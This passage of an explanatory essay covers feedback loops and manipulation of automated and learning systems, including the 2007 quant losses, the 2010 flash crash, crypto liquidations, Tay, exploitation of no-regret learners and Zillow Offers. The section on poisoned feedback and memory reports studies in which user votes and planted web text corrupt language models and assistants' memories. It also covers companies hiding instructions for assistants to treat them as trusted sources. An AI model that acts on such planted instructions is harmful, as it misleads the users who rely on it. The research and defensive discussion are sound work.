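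How far the sales move prices depends on *crowding*, the extent to which traders hold similar positions and are therefore hurt by one another's sales. A manager knows the fund's leverage but cannot see how many others would sell the same shares. If one fund's sale lowers prices by a negligible 0.1%, the same sale by 20 funds may lower them by 2%.

Quantitative funds had good reasons to resemble one another. Their researchers found the same patterns in the same historical data, and many used the same few commercial risk models. Traders that rely on language models may now share the same model in a similar way. Khandani and Lo also describe leverage as an arms race, in which a fund that borrowed less would have been safer but would have reported lower returns than its rivals.

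Cutting positions increased a fund's losses even apart from the effect on prices. In the simulation, a fund with a leverage of 8 that kept its positions the same size all week lost 1.7%. If it had reset its leverage to 8 every evening, it would have lost 5.5%, because it would have entered Friday's rebound with smaller positions. Many real funds had to cut their positions because their lenders set limits on losses and borrowing.

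### How well the explanation holds up

In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for traces of the sales in trading records. They ranked companies by five signals that quantitative funds commonly use, such as recent price rises and the value of a company's assets relative to its share price. If funds were closing positions based on these signals, trading should have been unusually heavy in the companies at the top and bottom of the rankings. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between companies. Before July, they had never explained more than 5% that year.

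The second paper also dates the start of the episode earlier, since some funds seem to have begun closing positions in July. Prices at five-minute intervals point to a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m.

A version of the contrarian strategy that traded every five minutes lost money on 6 and 7 August and far more on the 8th. Khandani and Lo suspect that hedge funds acting as informal market makers saw the early losses and stopped trading, which they were free to do. Their departure would have removed the buyers who normally absorb such sales, much as in Aldridge's model, where the market makers all leave at once. Staying in the market could be profitable, since a contrarian portfolio set up on 8 August and held for five days earned 8.2% at a leverage of 2.

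All of this evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions or their brokers' records. They repeatedly call their conclusions tentative. They cannot tell whether a lender forced the first sale. Several managers might instead have each decided to borrow less after the July mortgage losses, without realising how many others held the same shares. In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the people directly involved might not have fully understood it.

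Other accounts mostly add to this explanation. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) draws on conversations with fund managers, who described the shares they owned falling while the shares they had sold short rose, as would happen if funds were closing such positions. *The Nature of Alpha* (2011) proposes rising volatility as a further cause, because strategies that bet on prices converging tend to lose money when volatility rises, but it still attributes the crisis itself to a squeeze in crowded positions. Rising volatility alone would also not easily explain why the losses began on two days when the wider market was quiet.

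Later data on individual funds give mixed evidence of crowding. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) compares what hedge funds bought and sold in each quarter, and finds unusually similar purchases in the quarter that ended in September 2007. But the holdings were recorded almost two months after the crisis, so they probably don't show what funds sold during it. The similar purchases may even be a result of the crisis, if the funds were rebuilding their positions afterwards.

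Sias, Turtle and Zykaj (2016), in *Hedge Fund Crowds and Mispricing*, found that hedge funds' share portfolios are "remarkably independent" of one another. This is evidence against the idea that hedge funds in general move as a crowd. It is weaker evidence against the account of August 2007, which assumes only that one group of funds within a varied industry was similar.

The best support for the mechanism comes from mutual funds. In *Quantitative Investing and Market Instability*, Beggs, Brogaard and Hill-Kleespie compared forced sales by quantitative and traditional mutual funds. For sales of the same size, the quantitative funds' effect on market instability was more than eight times as large, which the researchers attribute partly to the funds' similar strategies. In *Short Interest, Crowding and Liquidity Crises*, Chan and Tan found the same pattern of sharp loss and recovery in 2020,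 when quantitative funds cut their positions during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Crowded positions caused losses again in October 2026, when hedge funds sold shares in companies that had benefited from the artificial intelligence boom. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), a trade-press report based on Goldman Sachs data, describes one session in the week to 15 October. Systematic funds, which trade by model, and funds that combine several strategies each lost about 1% that day, while funds run by human stock pickers lost 0.9%. From the pandemic to the end of 2025, these three groups had never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day, but in 2026 they did so three times.

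These joint losses are weaker evidence of crowding than the losses of August 2007, because the wider market was also falling. South Korea's main share index dropped more than 7% on 15 October. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* lists geopolitical shocks and volatile credit markets as causes alongside crowded technology positions.

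## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: an algorithm that reacted to volume it helped create

On 6 May 2010 a loop between trading programs caused damage in minutes, whereas the losses of August 2007 had built up over days as fund managers and lenders reacted to falling prices. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and then rebounded.

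The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. The buyer gains $50 for each point the index rises and loses $50 for each point it falls, and the seller's gains and losses are the reverse. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as a *hedge*, so that if the market falls, it earns money on the contracts while its shares lose value.

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. Their staffs' final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, came out that September and remains the standard account.

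### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and by early afternoon there were far fewer buy orders than usual. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large fund manager began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The joint report does not name the firm, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed.

The firm used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no price limit and no minimum time. In an earlier sale of this kind, the firm had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the firm sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

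The main buyers at first included *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs trade very often and seldom hold a position for long.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts. High-frequency traders buy some of its contracts and build up a net holding of about 3,300. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of these contracts. In the same minutes they trade nearly 140,000, a third of all volume. |
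| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their net holding changes by only about 200. The E-mini has now lost more than 5% since 2:41. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's system pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
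| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its level before the fall. |

The pause came from a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half a per cent, the system stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and trading restarts with an auction.

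The five-second pause did little to slow the selling program, since it removed only about a twelfth of a minute's volume. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It must then have sold the other 40,000 in six or seven minutes, more than twice as fast. The price rose anyway because buyers had come back. In the 23 minutes of the recovery, investors building long positions bought more than 110,000 contracts net. Craig Donohue, the chief executive of CME Group, which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving the market a chance to find those buyers. The timing fits his explanation, although a single episode cannot show what would have happened without a pause.

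Individual shares hit their lowest prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. The fall had spread to them through *arbitrageurs*, traders who profit from price differences between markets. When E-minis became cheap relative to the shares in the index, arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the shares. Many market makers in shares then widened their spreads or withdrew. Some of the remaining quotes were placeholders at prices such as one cent, which firms posted only to meet a duty to quote at all times. An order to sell at the best available price could now be filled at one of these placeholder prices.

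Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. Many of the orders came from small investors, and some of these were stop orders meant to limit losses. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

### The volume loop

Large investors often tie their sales to trading volume. This is sensible in ordinary conditions, because volume is usually high when many investors are active, and a sale that makes up a small share of it should have little effect on the price.

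Volume counts how often contracts change hands, so a buyer who resells a second later adds to it without reducing the number of contracts for sale. If a contract passes through ten high-frequency firms before an investor keeps it, volume rises by eleven, though the market has absorbed only one contract. On 6 May, high-frequency firms passed the contracts the program had sold among themselves in this way, which raised volume and made the program sell faster. In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the economist Donald Marron identified this loop as the core of the joint report's explanation.

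The strength of the loop depends on how much trading each sale sets off. Suppose that other traders exchange N contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and that each contract the program sells leads to k trades within the minute, counting the sale itself. If the program sells s(t) contracts in minute t, its sales in the next minute are

s(t+1) = 0.09 × (N + k · s(t)).

Each extra contract sold in one minute adds 0.09k contracts to the next minute's sales. If k is below 1/0.09, or about 11.1, the program's selling rate levels off. Above that, the rate keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The table uses N = 6,000, close to the average on the three days before the crash.

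| Trades per contract sold (k) | Sales in minute 1 | Sales in minute 10 | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 593 | 127 minutes |
| 5 | 540 | 981 | 77 minutes |
| 10 | 540 | 3,517 | 22 minutes |
| 12 | 540 | 7,823 | 14 minutes |

The real sale took about 20 minutes, but this does not mean that k was near 10, because frightened investors were also trading heavily for their own reasons, which put N well above 6,000. Total volume does not show which trades the program set off and which would have happened anyway. The program's input had the same defect, as did the trading log in the opening example of the $10 share.

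The number of waiting buy orders would have been a better guide than volume, because it was falling while volume rose. At its average speed up to 2:45, the program could have used up the last 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders in under 25 seconds. A price limit or a minimum time for the sale would also have weakened the loop, and neither requires estimating k.

The program did not learn. Its target stayed at 9% throughout, and given the same volume figures it would have behaved the same way on any other day. Only its input changed, partly because its own sales added to the volume.

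### What the fast traders did

The exchange's confidential records identify the buyer's and seller's accounts in every trade. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used these records to study the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini between 3 and 6 May. An early version of the analysis had informed the joint report.

The researchers looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little. An account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5% of its trading volume, and its minute-by-minute holdings had to stay within an even tighter band. The researchers classed the 16 most active of these accounts as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. Because they used data from the earlier days, an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect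 its classification.

High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts net on any of the four days, and Market Makers never held more than 1,500, both small amounts compared with the 75,000 contracts for sale. While the price was falling, investors who were reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. Traders classified as Opportunistic Traders bought most of the excess. Some of them could hold more E-minis because they were selling shares at the same time.

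The researchers then estimated how each group's holdings changed with the price, second by second, and whether this relationship was different during the fall. For Market Makers it was. For High Frequency Traders, only one of the price terms changed detectably, and a joint test found no significant change. (The fall lasted 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest one.)

Even on ordinary days, High Frequency Traders tended to sell in the same second as the price fell and to buy as it rose, whereas a traditional market maker buys as the price falls. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for 34% of aggressive buying, meaning purchases that accept an offer already in the order book. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before the best offer price moved up, and 15% in the first 100 at the new price. Their aggressive selling followed almost the same pattern when the price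 moved down.

Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this as "stale quote sniping", in which a fast trader accepts a slower trader's offer just before the price moves. This is a form of adverse selection for the slower trader and makes standing offers more expensive to maintain. The study does not show that sniping drove market makers away on 6 May, though some market maker accounts did not trade that day.

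Fast traders could thus have made the fall worse without changing their strategy. They bought from the selling program, reached their usual limits and sold again. In Kyle's lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, this strategy resembles that of human market makers in earlier decades but is much faster. Selling 2,000 contracts would be trivial in a normal market, but a few minutes later the order book held buy orders for only about 1,000.

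Earlier versions of the study stated that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but amplified it. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, attributes this finding to the published 2017 article, which makes a weaker claim. The article reports that these traders' sales coincided with large further falls in price, but it treats the link between their holdings and prices as a correlation, because each affects the other. The evidence that they did not start the crash is stronger than the evidence on how much they added to it.

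### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, objected to the attention on one seller and said the day after the joint report's release that its markets and safeguards had worked properly. In its statement, which the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduced in part, it said that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It added that the orders were legitimate hedging and that market sentiment had been poor well before they arrived.

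The last two points are sound. The regulators accepted that the sale was a hedge, and the joint report describes a market that was already volatile and short of buyers before 2:32. But the percentages compare the sale with volume, the same measure that failed in the program. The sale was very large relative to the shortage of buyers. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, roughly the entire gap of 34,000 between longer-term selling and buying. If everyone else had acted the same way without it, longer-term selling and buying would have been nearly equal.

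But the size of the sale alone cannot explain the crash. Two one-day sales in the previous 12 months were at least as large, one of them by the same firm, and neither caused a comparable crash. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". A fall of this size probably required a large sale, a thin market and a rule that sold faster as volume rose.

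Kirilenko and colleagues note that other researchers have emphasised different parts of the episode. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) found signs that adverse selection had been unusually severe for hours beforehand, which would help explain why buyers were scarce. Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, leaving the futures market without the arbitrageurs who normally absorb such sales. The data firm Nanex argued that the large seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers, so others must have pushed the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen examined the seller's orders and found that half were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

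In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a house in west London and was suspected of contributing to the crash. American authorities accused him of *spoofing*, which is placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. A spoofer might post large sell orders slightly above the current price. Other traders see what looks like heavy supply and lower their own prices, and the spoofer buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders. Sarao's program moved its sell orders with the market, so that they stayed close to the price but seldom traded.

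According to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*, the CFTC held that Sarao had contributed to the crash. CME Group (2015) replied that both it and the regulators had found that the futures market did not cause the crash, but it offered to look at new information. Its claim is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which places the triggering sale in the futures market. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a Chicago judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

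The plea established that Sarao had manipulated the market, but not how much his manipulation contributed to the crash on 6 May. According to the authorities, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. His false sell orders could still have helped discourage buyers earlier in the afternoon. The account-level study cannot test this because its data include only orders that traded, and a successful spoofer cancels false orders before they trade.

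### Forced sales in crypto markets, October 2025

On 10 and 11 October 2025, a similar loop operated through prices instead of volume. Many cryptocurrency traders had borrowed heavily, and exchanges automatically close such a position once its losses have used up most of the trader's collateral. After President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, prices dropped and the automatic closures began. Each forced sale could lower prices further and trigger another, as it could for the leveraged funds of 2007, but here no manager decided when to sell. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed in 24 hours, held by over 1.6 million traders. That figure measures the size of the positions, not how much of the fall came from forced sales rather than the tariff news.

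One part of the episode closely resembles the algorithm's use of volume in 2010. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, used prices from its own market to value some of its customers' collateral, including USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar. Selling pushed USDe down to about 65 cents on Binance while it stayed near a dollar elsewhere. The low local price made customers' collateral look inadequate, which set off more forced sales. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation to customers who had used USDe and two similar tokens as collateral. The rules for closing positions were fixed, as the 9% target had been, and no learning system is known to have caused either crash.

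## Tay and the manipulation of learning systems

Unlike the selling program of 2010, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was meant to learn from the people it talked to. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016 and gave it the style of a 19-year-old American. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and expected it to become smarter the more people talked to it. Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person. A similar Microsoft chatbot, Xiaoice, was already talking to 15 million people in China.

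Within hours, a post on the message board 4chan urged people to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, and Tay soon tweeted similar language. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first and last messages, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the tweets did not reflect how the company had designed Tay.

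Many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copies of what users told it to say, according to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database. CNN (2016) reported that users could make Tay post anything by telling it to "repeat after me". Copying on request requires no learning, so Tay would have done it from the moment it went online.

Other offensive replies came without such a request. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay's answer mentioned Adolf Hitler. A later account in the AI Incident Database attributes this reply to what trolls had taught Tay, but the public data used to train Tay could also have produced it. Outsiders could not check, because they had no way to put the same question to a copy of Tay from before the launch. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned from hateful users.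 Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can control what a chatbot posts, but weak evidence that they can control what it learns. Better evidence for the second claim comes from game theory and later experiments.

### Rewarding a learner in order to exploit it

An opponent who knows how a learner updates can choose which experiences to give it. Many standard algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the highest average reward so far. The learner keeps a running total of the reward each action would have produced. If one action's total is more than γT below another's in a game of T rounds, the learner picks the worse action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. A simple example is follow-the-leader, the rule that steadied the trading program with c = 0.8.

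*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit a mean-based buyer. Suppose the seller offers one item in each of 600 rounds. The item's value to the buyer varies at random and is $0.25 in half of the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. A seller who charges the same price in every round can expect to earn at most $150 in total, and prices of $0.25, $0.50 and $1 all achieve this.

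Instead, the seller gives the item away for 300 rounds and then charges $1. For each value, the buyer's software keeps a total of what buying in every round so far would have earned at that value.

| Value to the buyer | Total after 300 free rounds | Change per round at a price of $1 | Software stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $75 | −$0.75 | after round 400 |
| $0.50 | $150 | −$0.50 | not before the end |
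| $1.00 | $300 | none | not before the end |

The seller makes a sale in every round from 301 to 400 and earns $100. In the last 200 rounds the software buys only when the value is $0.50 or more, which is half the time, so the seller earns another $100. The total of $200 is a third more than any fixed price would bring.

When the item is worth $0.50, the software pays twice its value for 300 rounds, yet it has no regret. Its total ends at zero, the same as if it had never bought. It would have earned more by buying only while the item was free, but regret doesn't count that option because it isn't a fixed choice. By adding more options and timing them carefully, the seller can collect nearly the item's whole value to the buyer, about $300, without knowing how often each value occurs.

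This schedule works only on a buyer who will consider paying more than the item is worth. But a buyer who never considers this is still not fully protected. Suppose the seller accepts bids of $0.50 from the start and bids of $0.25 only after round 200, and winners pay their bids. When the item is worth $1, the lower bid earns more per round once it is available, but its total does not catch up until round 600. The software therefore keeps bidding $0.50, and the seller earns $175.

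Braverman and colleagues cite earlier research in which most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing were consistent with no-regret learning. The buyer in their model is therefore realistic, but the research does not show that any seller has used such a schedule. The buyer's behaviour is also more reasonable than it looks, because a learner cannot tell at first whether a run of high prices is an anomaly or the new norm.

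### Learners that resist

One remedy is to have the buyer also compare its results with what it would have earned by acting as if its value were lower. The software stopped after round 400 when its value was $0.25, so its regret at $0.50 would then include what it lost by not doing the same. Braverman and colleagues construct such a learner and prove that no seller can do noticeably better against it over a long game than by charging the best fixed price.

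*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the question to other games. Its benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, what a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player choose the best reply. Under mild assumptions, an opponent can get close to this value against any no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner with three or more actions, the opponent can sometimes get much more.

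In one example, the learner chooses among three actions, here A, B and C, over 1,000 rounds. For the first 500, the opponent plays so that the learner's payoff is slightly above zero for A, −1 for B and zero for C. The learner soon settles on A, and the opponent gets almost nothing. The opponent then changes its play so that the payoff is −1 for A and 1 for B, while C still gives zero. A's total soon falls below C's. B is now the best action, but its total has to climb back from −500, so the learner plays C almost until the end. The opponent gets 2 in nearly all of those rounds, or about 1 per round over the whole game, compared with a Stackelberg value of zero.

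The learner again has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned much more than zero over all 1,000 rounds. But if it had played B whenever it played C, it would have gained about 500. *Swap regret* counts such missed gains by comparing each action with the best replacement for it in the rounds where the learner used it. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent cannot beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting margin against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if the learner has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. (The buyer above chooses only between buying and not buying, but its changing value takes it outside the two-action result.)

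Achieving lower swap regret generally takes more experience, because the learner must compare every action with every other one. The learner can also try to hide its preferences, so that an opponent has to probe to discover them. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that accepts a limited "regret budget" to resist such probing, giving up some earnings to become harder to exploit. As of October 2026, theorists were still studying how much an opponent can gain, in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) and *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026).

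The payoffs in all these games are real, even when the opponent arranges them to mislead, but a trader that learns from an order book may also meet false data. If it has learned that prices tend to rise when buy orders pile up, a spoofer like Sarao could place false buy orders and sell to the learner when it buys. False orders distort a fixed rule's decisions only while they are on display, whereas a learner also keeps the episode in its data. If its own purchases pushed the price up for a while, the data would strengthen the pattern that the spoofer exploits. If it lost money often enough, it might start to ignore honest orders as well. Learning only from completed trades would make deception more expensive, because a cancelled order usually costs little, but the learner would lose the information in honest orders.

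### Owners who mislead their own agents

The owner of a learning agent may also gain by giving it false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents that minimise regret on behalf of owners who tell the agents their goals. In one example, two firms each let an agent decide how much to produce. With the figures rescaled to whole numbers, the price is 120 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 60 to make. The table shows the long-run averages.

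| Costs that A and B report | Output of A and B | Price | True profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

If firm A reports a cost of 45, its agent produces more than A's true cost justifies. B's agent learns that the market is crowded and cuts its output, and A gains more from that cut than it loses by overproducing. A's agent would not overproduce on its own, because it only responds to past results and never tries to influence its rival. But B's owner has the same incentive to misreport. When both owners report 48, neither can gain by changing only its own report, and both earn less than if they had both reported their true costs. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

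In this kind of market, honest reports are stable only if production costs nothing or one firm would produce nothing anyway. In some other games, where the owners' interests are opposed, both misreport and get the same payoffs as if they had been honest. In others, misreporting leaves both better off. The analysis assumes that the agents play long enough for their average behaviour to settle. Where the analysis applies, the goal written into an agent is poor evidence of what its owner wants.

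### Poisoned feedback and memory

Experiments on language models now provide the evidence about learning that Tay could not. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user with no special access could change a model for everyone by prompting it and voting on its answers. In one test, votes supporting a false claim about an invented animal made up a tenth of 2,000 training examples. After training, a small open model chose the false claim in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would probably not have revealed the attack.

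The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. False financial news still succeeded in 73% of multiple-choice tests when harmless examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1. Open-ended answers were harder to change. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but it repeated invented facts only when the poisoned votes were very numerous, and in just 16% of its answers even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Commercial services may have safeguards that these experiments did not include.

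An attacker can manipulate an agent more quickly through its stored notes, because they can influence it without any training. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to plant false memories about a user in AI assistants. The assistants stored them in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 95% with the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6.

Agents do not always act on the false memories they store. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single poisoned observation and followed them through later tasks with five different memory systems. The agents acted on it at least once in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system, and in 30% to 71% after the researchers tailored the text to each system. One system, Graphiti, almost always stored the poisoned text but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks. The attack was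 also weaker when memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. Agents then acted on the tailored text in at most about 5% of later tasks, and in none with one of the systems.

Yang and colleagues also found a feedback loop. An agent that acts on a false memory may record what it did, and the new record can repeat the false instruction. Several such entries can make the instruction look like established practice, and deleting the original entry may no longer be enough.

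Businesses have already tried to influence assistants in this way. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different examples from 31 legitimate companies, many of them behind website buttons that offered an AI summary. The hidden text asked the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These figures are for attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time.

### What protection costs

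Stronger forms of regret do not help against false memories, because they evaluate a learner on the payoffs it records, whether or not those records are true. Operators can instead filter what enters the data, but *SMSR* (2026) points out that an agent's memory is useful because ordinary interactions can write to it, and an attacker uses the same route. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against hidden instructions only partly cover memory attacks. In July 2026, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found no earlier work that measured how much a defence against poisoned tool results would reduce an agent's usefulness.

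*MemoryDojo* reports that Mem0, a memory system that stores extracted facts instead of whole sessions, stored the poisoned text least often. In the test with a long history, Mem0 also gave the fewest correct answers about that history, 64% compared with 77% for the best system. The systems differ in many other ways, so extracting facts may not be the reason.

Discarding user feedback has drawbacks too. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that models fixed the problems users had pointed out far more reliably when they could see the feedback. Language models acting as judges often preferred worse answers to the corrected ones, so an automatic filter built on such a judge might throw away the most useful corrections. Feedback can also be scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), users of the Meta AI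 chatbot gave a "love" reaction to only about 0.1% of its messages.

An operator can also limit how much one user or trading partner can change the model. Since the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share, the limit should be a fixed count for each user, not a percentage of the data. Keeping each user's memories separate would also stop one user's false entries from reaching others. Both measures slow learning when a single user is right and everyone else is wrong, as the best-informed trader in a market may be. Limits on each user do little against many people acting together, as Tay's attackers did, or against one person with many accounts. They also cannot prevent the drift that ordinary users cause without malice, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

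## Zillow Offers: a buyer whose offers were accepted when they were too high

Zillow, an American property website, made offers to homeowners, who accepted those that suited them and refused the rest. That alone can cost a buyer money, even if the sellers don't set out to mislead a learning system as Tay's attackers did.

Zillow began buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers, starting with small trials in Phoenix and Las Vegas, according to Fortune (2022). Companies of this kind, known as *iBuyers*, value a home with software, offer the owner cash within hours and resell the home a few months later. At first, Zillow based its offers on both an algorithm's estimate and the judgment of pricing analysts. It renovated homes where necessary before putting them on the market.

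Zillow therefore had to predict prices three to six months ahead. On an earnings call (Zillow, 2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the company had wanted to be a market maker and not to bet on house prices. Its target was to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home.

Zillow already had a well-known valuation model, the Zestimate. Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) gives the model's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. The error is probably smaller for listed homes partly because the asking price is evidence of value. The larger figure matters more for an iBuyer, because many of its sellers never list their homes. On a $300,000 home, an error of 7.26% is about $21,800.

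### Nine months of growth and a sudden closure

House prices rose unusually fast in early 2021, and Zillow earned 5.76% on the homes it resold in the second quarter. That return was also a forecasting error, almost three times the target's limit.

Zillow then bought homes much faster. It bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021) lists 9,790 homes in inventory on 30 September, so the inventory must have roughly tripled in three months, from about 3,100. Its value had risen from $491 million at the start of the year to $3.76 billion, and borrowing under the company's credit lines had risen from $670 million to $2.67 billion.

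On 17 October, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would make no new offers for the rest of the year. Zillow blamed a labour shortage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). On 2 November, the company announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce, or about 2,000 people according to Fortune. In the announcement, Zillow (2021) reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them over the summer than it now expected to get back. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million in such losses by the end of the year, but later reported that they were smaller than expected.

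The homes already resold had given little warning. Zillow's accounts imply an average profit, after interest, of about $18,700 on each home sold in the first half of the year, and they show $7,081 on each home sold in the third quarter. The write-down came to about $31,000 for each home still in stock, or 7.5% of what the stock had cost. (This includes the expected cost of selling.)

### Why an offer that is right on average loses money

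Suppose a company offers $300,000 for each of 100 homes that look identical to its software. Half are worth $280,000 and half $320,000, so the offer is right on average. In each group, half the owners know what their home is worth and refuse anything less. The other half accept the offer.

| | 50 homes worth $280,000 | 50 homes worth $320,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner knows the value | 25 accept | 25 refuse |
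| Owner does not know | 25 accept | 25 accept |

The company buys 75 homes, and 50 of them are the cheaper kind. The 75 homes are worth $293,333 on average, so the company loses an average of $6,667 per home even though its estimate is unbiased. Its errors do not cancel out, because the owners who refuse are those whose homes would have been bargains. This is adverse selection, and the company can break even only by offering $293,333, the average value of the homes whose owners accept.

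Glosten and Milgrom (1985) derived this rule for a market maker in shares, in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders*. Suppose that a share is worth $280 or $320 with equal chance, that half of all traders know which, and that the other half buy or sell at random. Three quarters of the sales to the market maker then happen when the share is worth $280, so the market maker has to buy at $290 and, by the same reasoning, sell at $310. It would need this $20 spread even if it had no costs and made no profit. Simulated market makers that learn their prices by trial and error face the same problem. A sale is a sign that the share is worth less, so a market maker can lower its next quote for the same share, whereas an iBuyer that offers too much for a house then owns it and can't lower the offer.

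iBuyers protect themselves by paying less. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that they paid 3.6% less than other buyers for homes with the same recorded features, in the same area and at the same time. On the $300,000 offer, that discount would be $10,800, more than enough to cover the loss of $6,667. But if 80% of owners knew the value of their homes, the loss would be $13,333 and the discount would no longer cover it.

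The companies also avoid homes that are hard to value. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers bought nothing in the quarter of the market where a standard pricing formula was least accurate. Among the homes they bought, they earned least on those difficult to price. A formula based on recorded features explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of homes that iBuyers traded, compared with 68% for other sales. Some of the remaining variation comes from things like the view or a neighbour's neglected house, which an owner knows about and software may miss.

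### What the buyer never observes

The company in the example sees resale prices for the 75 homes it bought but not for the 25 it failed to buy. This is *selective observation*, in which a decision determines which outcomes the decision-maker sees. Cursor's Tab model likewise has no outcome data for the suggestions it withholds.

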